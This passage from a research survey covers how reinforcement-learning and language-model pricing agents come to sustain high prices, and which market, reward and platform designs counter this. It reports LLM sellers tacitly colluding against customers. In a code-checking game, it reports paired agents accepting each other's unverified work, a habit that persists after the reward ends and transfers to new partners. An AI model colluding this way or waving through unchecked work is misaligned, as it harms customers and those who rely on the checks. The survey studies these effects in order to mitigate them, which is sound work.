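The result also depends on whether performance during training counts. When the researchers judged agents only by their final strategies, the equilibrium discount factor rose to 0.99 and the exploration rate to 0.44. Firms that train in simulation first are closer to this case, and Luo and colleagues found that such firms could rationally choose settings that yield high profits without any coordination. This weakens a test that Carissimo and colleagues propose for regulators, which treats steady high prices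 as evidence that firms coordinated their settings, because separately pretrained agents might also produce such prices.

Owners can choose a different algorithm as well as different settings, and they might not choose Q-learning, given how badly it did against Exp3. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* leaves that question open and studies only firms that have already committed to using learning algorithms.

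### Which partners to train with

A designer who controls every agent can make them differ in ways that independent firms might not. The evidence favours varying the agents' exploration schedules and algorithms over varying their costs. Pairs of different bandit algorithms ended close to competitive prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a language model paired with a Q-learner never reached sustained high prices, while two similar language models reached them after about 195 rounds. More sellers and some turnover should also help, provided the agents explore enough for the designer to trust the result.

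The effect of changing when agents set their prices is less predictable. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that memoryless Q-learners keep prices higher when they update at the same time, which supports staggering their updates. But Conjeaud cites work by Brown and MacKay (2023) in which unequal repricing speeds raised prices because the algorithms reacted directly to a rival's current price. Staggering is therefore safer among agents that cannot see each other's prices.

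The designer can also rotate partners during training. In the meta-game with equal costs, agents that had not trained together gained much less over 3,000 periods than over 10,000, so each pairing should probably last no more than a few thousand periods. Rotation could backfire if agents learn a strategy that coordinates with everyone, so the designer should finish by testing them with partners they have not trained with. For agents that share a fishing ground, it makes sense to do the opposite and use few agents, similar settings and lasting partners.

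A designer who controls only one agent gains little protection from choosing a less cooperative pretrained strategy if the agent keeps learning. In the meta-game, a low-profit strategy with fast learning cost its owner only about 0.001 per period, or 0.4% of its profit, but two such agents still reached an average Δ of about 0.5. With slow learning, Δ was about 0.3 and the cost rose to 5% of profit.

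The training partners should therefore cover the rivals the agent might meet, including strategies learned in separate training runs, sellers with different costs, a seller that always charges the competitive price, and a learner that keeps adapting after the agent has settled. This mix mainly protects the agent's owner from exploitation. To protect customers, the designer has to restrict the agent itself, for example with counterfactual updating, which can help customers even if only one seller uses it.

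## Working with language-model agents

A firm can also let a language model set its prices. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text that writes a reply to the text it receives, called the prompt. In most experiments with such agents, the model's weights stay fixed, so the designer has no learning rate or exploration rate to set and instead chooses the model, the instructions, and the amount of history in the prompt. The prompt contains recent prices and profits, and the agent adapts only because the prompt changes from period to period.

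### How small changes in instructions moved prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into the baseline market for 300 periods. The prompt asked each agent to maximise long-run profit. It gave the unit cost, a price ceiling and, for the last 100 periods, both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profits. It did not give the demand formula or say that the rival was a program. Because a language model keeps no memory between calls, each agent also wrote plans and insights that went into its next prompt.

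The researchers tested two endings to the instructions, with 21 runs each. The profit ending repeated the goal and warned against actions that "undermine profitability". The undercutting ending encouraged risky experiments and stated that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both endings, but they were much higher with the profit ending, sometimes above the monopoly level. With the undercutting ending, the average price was 1.69 and the profit gain Δ was about 0.55. Agents given the profit ending also answered, when asked, that undercutting sells more, so knowledge of demand doesn't explain the difference in prices.

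The wording of the instructions also affected agents' profits in auctions. Two agents bid for an item they valued equally, and the winner paid its own bid. Each bidder's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value when the instructions stressed that low bids mean low payments, and 0.6% when they stressed that high bids win more often.

Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the pricing runs and replaced an agent's plans with a single sentence. A sentence about avoiding a price war raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, while one about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The researchers also deleted the agent's insights each time, but that alone can't explain why the two sentences had opposite effects.

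An agent's fear of a price war doesn't prove that a price cut would start one. With the profit ending, an agent lowered its price by only about 0.01 after its rival had cut by 0.10. If both agents charged 1.78 and one cut permanently to 1.66, the researchers estimate that the other would gradually lower its price to only about 1.76, and the undercutter would earn 0.341 per period instead of 0.322. Q-learners responded to a cut by dropping to about 1.54. The estimates mostly reflect small, routine price changes, so the agents might react more strongly to a large cut. Still, the estimates don't establish collusion in the strict sense. Fish and colleagues use the word for any high prices that learning algorithms reach without human design.

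### What newer models have shown

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit ending with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, but Δ was only about 0.43. If both sellers had charged 1.79 throughout, Δ would have been 0.89, so they must have charged different prices from each other or sometimes charged so much that customers left.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, ran the same comparison on DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit ending and 29% of runs with the undercutting ending. With the undercutting ending, the average price was below the competitive level. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers. The model whose written reasoning most faithfully reflected the structure of its decisions still kept prices above the competitive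 level in both markets, so reading the agents' plans is not a sufficient safeguard.

Instructions about patience had inconsistent effects. When Fish and colleagues added a statement that earlier profit is preferable to later profit, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, though the agents wrote about price wars more often. Keppo and colleagues, in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, instead gave each agent a discount factor of 0.95 (patient) or 0 (short-sighted). The table shows average prices in the baseline market.

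| Two sellers | DeepSeek-R1, 32 billion weights | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| Both patient, one cannot see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 2.09 |
| Both patient, with an instruction to avoid collusion | not tested | 1.04 |

The short-sighted DeepSeek agents charged the competitive price. GPT-5-mini's prices overshot in both directions. A seller charging 1.05 that cared only about current profit could have more than tripled that profit by charging 1.30. The instruction to avoid collusion lowered prices just as far, whereas Garra's warning to DeepSeek-V3.1 only reduced high prices. A designer can't assume an instruction will work equally well on another model.

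Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of sellers, but they compared every price with the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers join, so their percentages understate the markup in larger markets. The next table uses benchmarks recalculated from the demand formula. Δ is calculated as if all sellers charged the average price, and the last column gives the 2020 results of Calvano and colleagues.

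| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Language models' price | Implied Δ | Q-learners' Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 0.36 | not tested |

Three language models charged the monopoly price. Five never settled on a price within 1,000 periods. The figure reported for those five is the lowest price in the last period, which was still 15% above the competitive level.

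### Four model families in one market

Jun Yeong Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* tested whether customers are protected when sellers use different models. In each run, four AI sellers set prices for 200 periods without communicating. The study tested 11 combinations of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models, with 20 runs of each. All were their providers' cheapest models, with reasoning at the lowest setting. Each agent saw the last 20 periods and its own short notes, and its instructions mentioned neither undercutting nor coordination.

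The table shows results for the last 50 periods. Consumer surplus is scaled so that 0 is the monopoly outcome and 1 is the competitive outcome.

| Sellers | Average Δ | Runs that settled | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 19 | 0.21 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 19 | −0.19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 14 | 0.76 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 20 | −0.01 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 14 | 0.32 |
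| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 16 | 0.69 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 3 | 0.85 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 2 | 0.91 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 5 | 0.94 |

Δ was sometimes low even when prices were high. Four GPT agents charged 2.62 on average, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and lost so many customers that they earned less than they would have under competition.

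Four of the 20 all-Gemini runs stayed at 3.00, the price every Gemini agent chose in the first period. Each seller earned about 0.034 per period at that price, but one that cut to 1.80 would have earned 0.54 in the period of the cut. The agents described the 3.00 price as a stable cooperative equilibrium. After 20 periods, the history in the prompt contained only that price, so it offered no evidence of what a cut would earn. Q-learners get stuck at a price for much the same reason.

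Gemini tended to lead prices up. It opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both cut their prices during the first 30 periods, then mostly stopped reacting. Markets with Gemini settled higher as a result, but Gemini gained less than the sellers that followed it. When paired with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and had a Δ of 0.59, while DeepSeek charged 1.79 and had a Δ of 0.87. Once the market had settled, Gemini lowered its price in response to only 22% of new undercuts, so DeepSeek could keep its advantage.

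In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In the market with one of each model, Claude earned the most, with a Δ of 0.16, ahead of DeepSeek at 0.12. Lee compares this to price leadership, where one firm keeps prices high and its rivals take its customers. When Q-learners explore by different amounts, the agent that exploits a settled partner also earns more.

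Mixing models had no reliable effect overall. The average Δ was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that could be due to chance, and no single mixture's effect remained significant on the main test after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence of lower profits was strongest for the market with one of each model. By contrast, pairs of different bandit algorithms nearly always competed. Using several suppliers is not a safeguard in itself, so a designer should test the exact combination of models.

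### What happens when the reward or the partner changes

A Q-learner that is still learning reacts quickly if its reward disappears. At the baseline settings, one period without profit lowers a Q-value of 6.44 to 6.39, below the 6.40 for undercutting in the earlier lock-in example. Language-model agents can continue the same behavior much longer after the reward disappears, as *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found in a game about checking work.

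Two agents each test a piece of code and then accept or reject the other's result. The rules let an agent accept only on seeing its partner's complete log, which is too long to send, so the agents should always reject. But they earn points for judging correctly whether the work was right, which usually favours accepting. Pairs learn to accept each other's summaries, and this harms anyone who relies on the check. Cahyono saved 15 histories per model after the second time both agents accepted, and continued each one under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents accepted.

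| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward ends without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward ends with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward ends, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward ends, past messages removed | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward ends, private reflections removed | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reward ends, reasons for past verdicts removed | 26% | 99% | 100% |
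| Reward ends, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent stopped joint acceptance because the newcomer always rejected. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts in the three cases. If the reward continued, newcomers learned to accept too. Gemini pairs with one experienced agent were coordinating within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 runs for pairs of new agents.

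Q-learners paired with new partners also return to high prices if they keep learning, but each of their strategies fits one particular partner. The language models had instead adopted a general habit of treating summaries as good enough, which they could apply to any partner. This is milder than price fixing, because an agent that followed the rule could not have accepted anything.

Cahyono also tried replacement in a small pricing pilot, but the fresh agents opened near the price ceiling, above the monopoly price, so the pilot could not show whether replacement restores competition. Wiping memory removes what an agent learned from its history, but the pilot shows that it does not remove the model's tendency to start with high prices.

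### How much history to include

For reinforcement learners, more history can make coordination easier. In *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum* (2026), agents with no history chose the lowest available price, while those with longer histories charged more.

The closest test with language models is a pilot by Cahyono with five GPT-6-Luna histories. After the reward ended, agents that remembered only the last two episodes immediately stopped accepting jointly. Among agents that remembered five episodes, joint acceptance faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, and ended by the fourth episode. Among agents that remembered the full history, it continued at 72%.

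A short history may not lower prices in a market. It removes evidence of past retaliation, but it also removes evidence of what other prices earned, which an agent charging 3.00 needs to discover that a lower price would raise its profit. A designer should test several history lengths and occasionally force each agent to try a different price, so that the history always contains some variation.

### Which lessons carry over

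| Lesson from reinforcement learners | With language models | What the designer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Less weight on the future lowers prices | Holds when the prompt gives a discount factor of 0, but not for a vague preference for early profit | State the horizon exactly and check for prices far below the competitive level |
| Hiding rivals' prices weakens coordination | Holds when one of two sellers cannot see them | Check that prices actually reach the competitive level |
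| High prices can come from a missed price cut | Holds, most clearly at 3.00 | Force cuts of several sizes and lengths |
| High prices take hundreds of thousands of periods to emerge | Reverses, since two patient DeepSeek-R1 agents settled after about 195 | Measure prices from the first period |
| Coordination depends on a particular partner | Reverses in the checking game, untested in pricing | Wipe every agent's full memory when replacing one |
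| Different algorithms coordinate poorly | Holds for a language model with a Q-learner, but not for every mix of language models | Test the combination that will be in use |

A designer can't feasibly compute an agent's exact best response because the agent's state includes free text. Instead, the designer can save a run, continue it many times with and without a forced price cut, and compare average profits. The repetitions matter because a language model's replies are partly random.

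Optimising the instructions brings back some of the risks of training. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had a language model rewrite the sellers' shared instructions after each round of markets. After three rounds, prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its monopoly level, although total profit did not change significantly. The new instructions also worked in markets with different demand.

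Researchers have only begun to study the effects of changing the weights too. Arslan and colleagues never saw a language model collude after policy-gradient training, and *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) tested retrained models in Fish and colleagues' market. In the checking game, *PROVE* (2026) reports that training a model with 27 billion weights cut joint acceptance to 1% of episodes, compared with 14–85% for ten untrained models. That training targeted the coordination itself, so the result is weak evidence of how training for profit would affect prices.

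## Changing rewards and market rules

An auctioneer or online marketplace cannot set the memory or exploration rate of the agents that trade there, but it can change the trading rules. A designer who trains the agents can also change their reward. In nearly all experiments so far, that reward has been each agent's own profit.

### Penalising retaliation

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, propose a training method called CURB. An agent pays a penalty if its prices depend on whether its rival has just undercut. CURB looks at the last 500 periods and counts a rival's price as an undercut if it is below the rival's recent median. It then compares the prices the agent charged after undercuts with those it charged at other times:

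reward = profit − λ × ½ × Σ |share of price p after undercuts − share of price p otherwise|

The sum runs over all prices, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and profit is measured as a fraction of monopoly profit. Suppose an agent normally charges 1.78 in 90% of periods and 1.54 in the rest, but after an undercut it charges 1.78 in only 20% of periods and 1.54 in the rest. The two distributions differ by 0.7, so at λ = 0.2 the penalty is 14% of monopoly profit.

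With this penalty alone, both agents could still charge the monopoly price whatever the other did. So every 100 periods, CURB also trains each agent on five invented experiences in which it undercuts its rival and the rival does not retaliate.

In the baseline market, CURB lowered the average Δ of tabular Q-learners from 0.88 to 0.003 at λ = 0.2, but had almost no effect at λ = 0.05. The price grid included the exact competitive price, so Δ could fall below the usual 0.12. The penalty alone lowered Δ only partly, and the invented experiences alone hardly changed it. With three sellers, Δ came close to zero only at λ = 0.5. CURB also worked in a Cournot market and substantially reduced Δ among deep Q-networks. Every run used a discount factor δ of 0.95, so CURB's effect on more patient agents is unknown.

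Sivachandran and Paleja also give a proof that a strong enough penalty rules out equilibria sustained by punishment, but the proof appears to have a gap. Once an agent's strategy is fixed, the penalty is the same whatever price it charges next, so it lowers every Q-value equally and leaves the agent's preferred prices unchanged. The proof assumes that the agent would switch to a whole new strategy with a smaller penalty, but a Q-learner only compares prices. In the experiments, the penalty varies as the 500-period window moves, which may be why CURB works anyway.

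Firms have little reason to adopt CURB, because ending the coordination costs each seller about 31% of its profit. Creating the invented experiences also requires a formula for profit. An agent that learns to ignore its rival's price cuts may also miss useful information, such as a fall in the cost of supplies.

### Why the auction format matters

The highest bidder pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) trained pairs of memoryless Q-learners to bid for an item that each valued at 1. Bids ran from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and δ was 0.99. If the auction is held only once, the only equilibrium in the second-price format is for both to bid 0.95, while in the first-price format both bidding 0.90 is also an equilibrium. Over 1,000 runs of a million auctions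 each, the auctioneer ended up earning 0.95 per auction in the second-price format and 0.24 on average in the first-price format.

The formats differ in what an agent learns from a higher bid. When both agents bid 0.20, each wins half the time. The table shows what one agent would earn on average from each bid if its rival stayed at 0.20.

| Bid | First-price profit | Second-price profit |
|---|---|---|
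| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

In the first-price auction, the agent learns to outbid its rival by one step. The rival then always loses, so it tries other bids until the two match again, perhaps at 0.25. Each now earns 0.375 per auction, but its profit estimate for bidding 0.20 is still higher, and the two may both return to that bid by chance.

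In the second-price auction, the winner earns the same however far it outbids its rival, so it has no reason to keep its bid close to the rival's. The two agents' bids tend to match again at a much higher level. If one agent later lowers its bid, the other has no reason to follow, whereas in a first-price auction it could save money by doing so.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations for the difference between the two auction formats. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy only in the second-price auction, but bids also became competitive when the winner paid mostly the second-highest bid and a little of its own. Limiting the agents' exploration to neighbouring bids barely changed the results, so the agents weren't simply overlooking the few profitable bids. But when exploration favoured low bids, agents bid low in both formats. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* also attributes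 the difference to exploration, which affects how long agents take to reach the competitive outcome.

With three bidders, low bids were harder to sustain in first-price auctions at a discount factor (δ) of 0.99, but they returned when the bidders were more patient, at a δ of 0.999.

The learning algorithm matters more than the auction format. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that the low bids in first-price auctions depend on how the Q-values are set, including their very high starting values. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), the format barely affected revenue from tabular Q-learners. Second-price auctions earned more from bandit algorithms, and first-price auctions earned more from pacing algorithms, which adjust bids to spread a budget over time. An auctioneer therefore needs to know how its bidders learn before choosing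 a format.

An auctioneer can also keep the first-price format and reveal the lowest bid that would have won. When Banchio and Skrzypacz let the agents use this information to update their estimates for bids they had not made, both agents ended up bidding about 0.90. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that bidders with memory might use the same information to collude.

Memory could also let bidders collude in a second-price auction. Two bidders can take turns winning, with the winner bidding 0.95 and the loser 0.05. The winner pays only 0.05, but a loser that won out of turn would pay 0.95. With these bids, taking turns is an equilibrium for any δ above about 0.03, compared with 0.63 in a first-price auction. The simulations didn't test this because the agents could not remember whose turn it was.

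### Steering customers to cheaper sellers

An online marketplace chooses which offers customers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) studied a rule called price-directed prominence, which shows customers only the sellers with the lowest prices.

The rule lowers prices but also reduces choice. In the baseline market, hiding one of two equally priced sellers harms customers as much as a price rise of 0.17. If both sellers had been charging 1.78, customers would gain only if the visible seller's price fell below about 1.61. Sellers that compete to be shown would cut their prices to cost. Two sellers that collude perfectly would lower theirs only from 1.925 to about 1.80, which would leave customers worse off.

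Patient sellers can still collude under this rule. When only one of two sellers is shown, they can sustain the monopoly price for any δ above 0.5; the threshold is about 0.40 when both are shown. In simulations with Q-learners, customers were less likely to benefit when δ was high. When they did benefit, consumer surplus sometimes rose by more than 35%.

A second rule also depends on past prices. A seller that cuts its price keeps its prominent place in later periods, as long as it doesn't raise its price again and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. A rival can no longer retaliate just by matching the cut. In theory, this prevents collusion even among almost infinitely patient sellers. In simulations, the rule lowered prices substantially even at high discount factors, and consumer surplus sometimes rose by more than 75%.

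The journal version of *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023) explains that rules of this kind stop sellers from taking turns being shown and sharing the profit. But the rules require the platform to treat sellers unequally, and customers still see fewer products.

A rule's effect can last after the rule is removed. Sivachandran and Paleja trained Q-learners under each rule and then showed customers both sellers again. Δ was 0.07 after the simple rule and 0.04 after the one that uses past prices. After the simple rule, though, one seller charged 1.45 on average and the other 1.72, so one price was fairly high despite the low Δ.

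### Letting the platform learn its rule

A platform can also use reinforcement learning to find its own rule. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Lepore and colleagues, 2022), the platform sets a price threshold, which can depend on the sellers' current prices, and hides any seller whose price is above it.

The platform has to judge a rule by how sellers behave after adapting to it. In each training episode, two Q-learning sellers therefore have 50,000 periods to respond to the rule. They then stop exploring, and the platform's reward is the consumer surplus over the next 30 periods. Training takes about 1,000 episodes. When the platform instead received a reward in every period, while the sellers were still adapting, its rules did no better than the steering rule that uses past prices.

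With the full method, consumer surplus came close to its maximum of about 0.94, well above its level under either steering rule. Both sellers stayed visible and charged the lowest profitable price on a grid of five, about 1.24. The competitive price is much higher, at 1.473, and would give a consumer surplus of 0.715. The learned rule thus works as a price cap and leaves each seller with about half its competitive profit.

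A fixed price threshold that suits one level of seller costs can shut down the market when costs rise. When Brero and colleagues raised the sellers' cost from 1 to 1.38 or 1.67, a fixed threshold left customers with no surplus. A threshold that responds to prices worked much better, but only after training in which sellers charged random prices in 40% of the reward periods. This taught the platform to accept higher prices when costs might justify them.

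All these runs used tabular Q-learners with a δ of 0.95. A cap should also restrain other learners, as long as they learn that a hidden product earns nothing.

### Keeping the cooperation a designer wants

Settings that help sellers collude also help agents cooperate in social dilemmas. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, by Barfuss and Meylahn, studies learners with one period of memory in a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent receives 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 1.5 and the other receives −0.2. Win-stay-lose-shift is an equilibrium only if the discount factor δ is above about 0.51 when agents explore 1% of the time, 0.60 at 10% and 0.93 at 30%. Lowering δ or keeping exploration high to protect customers from collusion can therefore also prevent this kind of cooperation.

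Agents also have to reach the equilibrium, and random variation in learning helps them do so. Barfuss and Meylahn first removed this variation by basing every update on the average result of the agents' current strategies. At most 40–50% of starting points then led to win-stay-lose-shift. When agents learned from batches of a few thousand actual periods, the share rose above 80%. They suggest that chance disrupts permanent defection and grim trigger more easily than win-stay-lose-shift. Changing the batch size had no consistent effect, but a designer who averages away noise to stabilize training could lose much of this cooperation.

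CURB can also prevent useful cooperation. On a shared fishing ground, boats can retaliate against overfishing by catching more themselves, and the threat of retaliation may be what makes restraint worthwhile. Sivachandran and Paleja point out that a designer can define defection so that the penalty applies only to coordination that harms third parties, but they did not test this. Changing auction formats or platform rules avoids the problem more simply, because it changes what agents earn in the market but not what they earn from fishing.

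Another way to separate the two cases is to put the outsider's loss into each agent's reward:

reward = own profit + w × consumer surplus

The table shows what different weights w would do in the baseline market, calculated from the demand formula.

| Weight w | Price in the one-shot equilibrium | Price that maximises the agents' joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47 | 1.93 |
| 0.25 | 1.36 | 1.77 |
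| 0.45 | 1.27 | 1.46 |
| 0.488 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

A small weight offers little protection. At a weight of 0.25, agents that coordinate perfectly would still charge 1.77, about the same as ordinary Q-learners. At 0.45, they would charge slightly less than the ordinary competitive price, and at about 0.488 they would have nothing to gain from coordinating. These figures describe the agents' incentives, so a designer would still have to check that the agents learn to respond to those incentives.

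The designer also needs a measure of the outsider's loss, but a rough one may be enough. In Brero and colleagues' experiments, the platform learned rules from a substitute for consumer surplus that used only prices and the number of sellers shown, and these rules were as good as those it learned from consumer surplus itself.

On a fishing ground where restraint harms nobody else, the term added to the reward does not change, and cooperation is still rewarded. If smaller catches raise the price of fish, however, buyers are outsiders too, and the designer has to decide how to weigh their loss against the survival of the fish stock.
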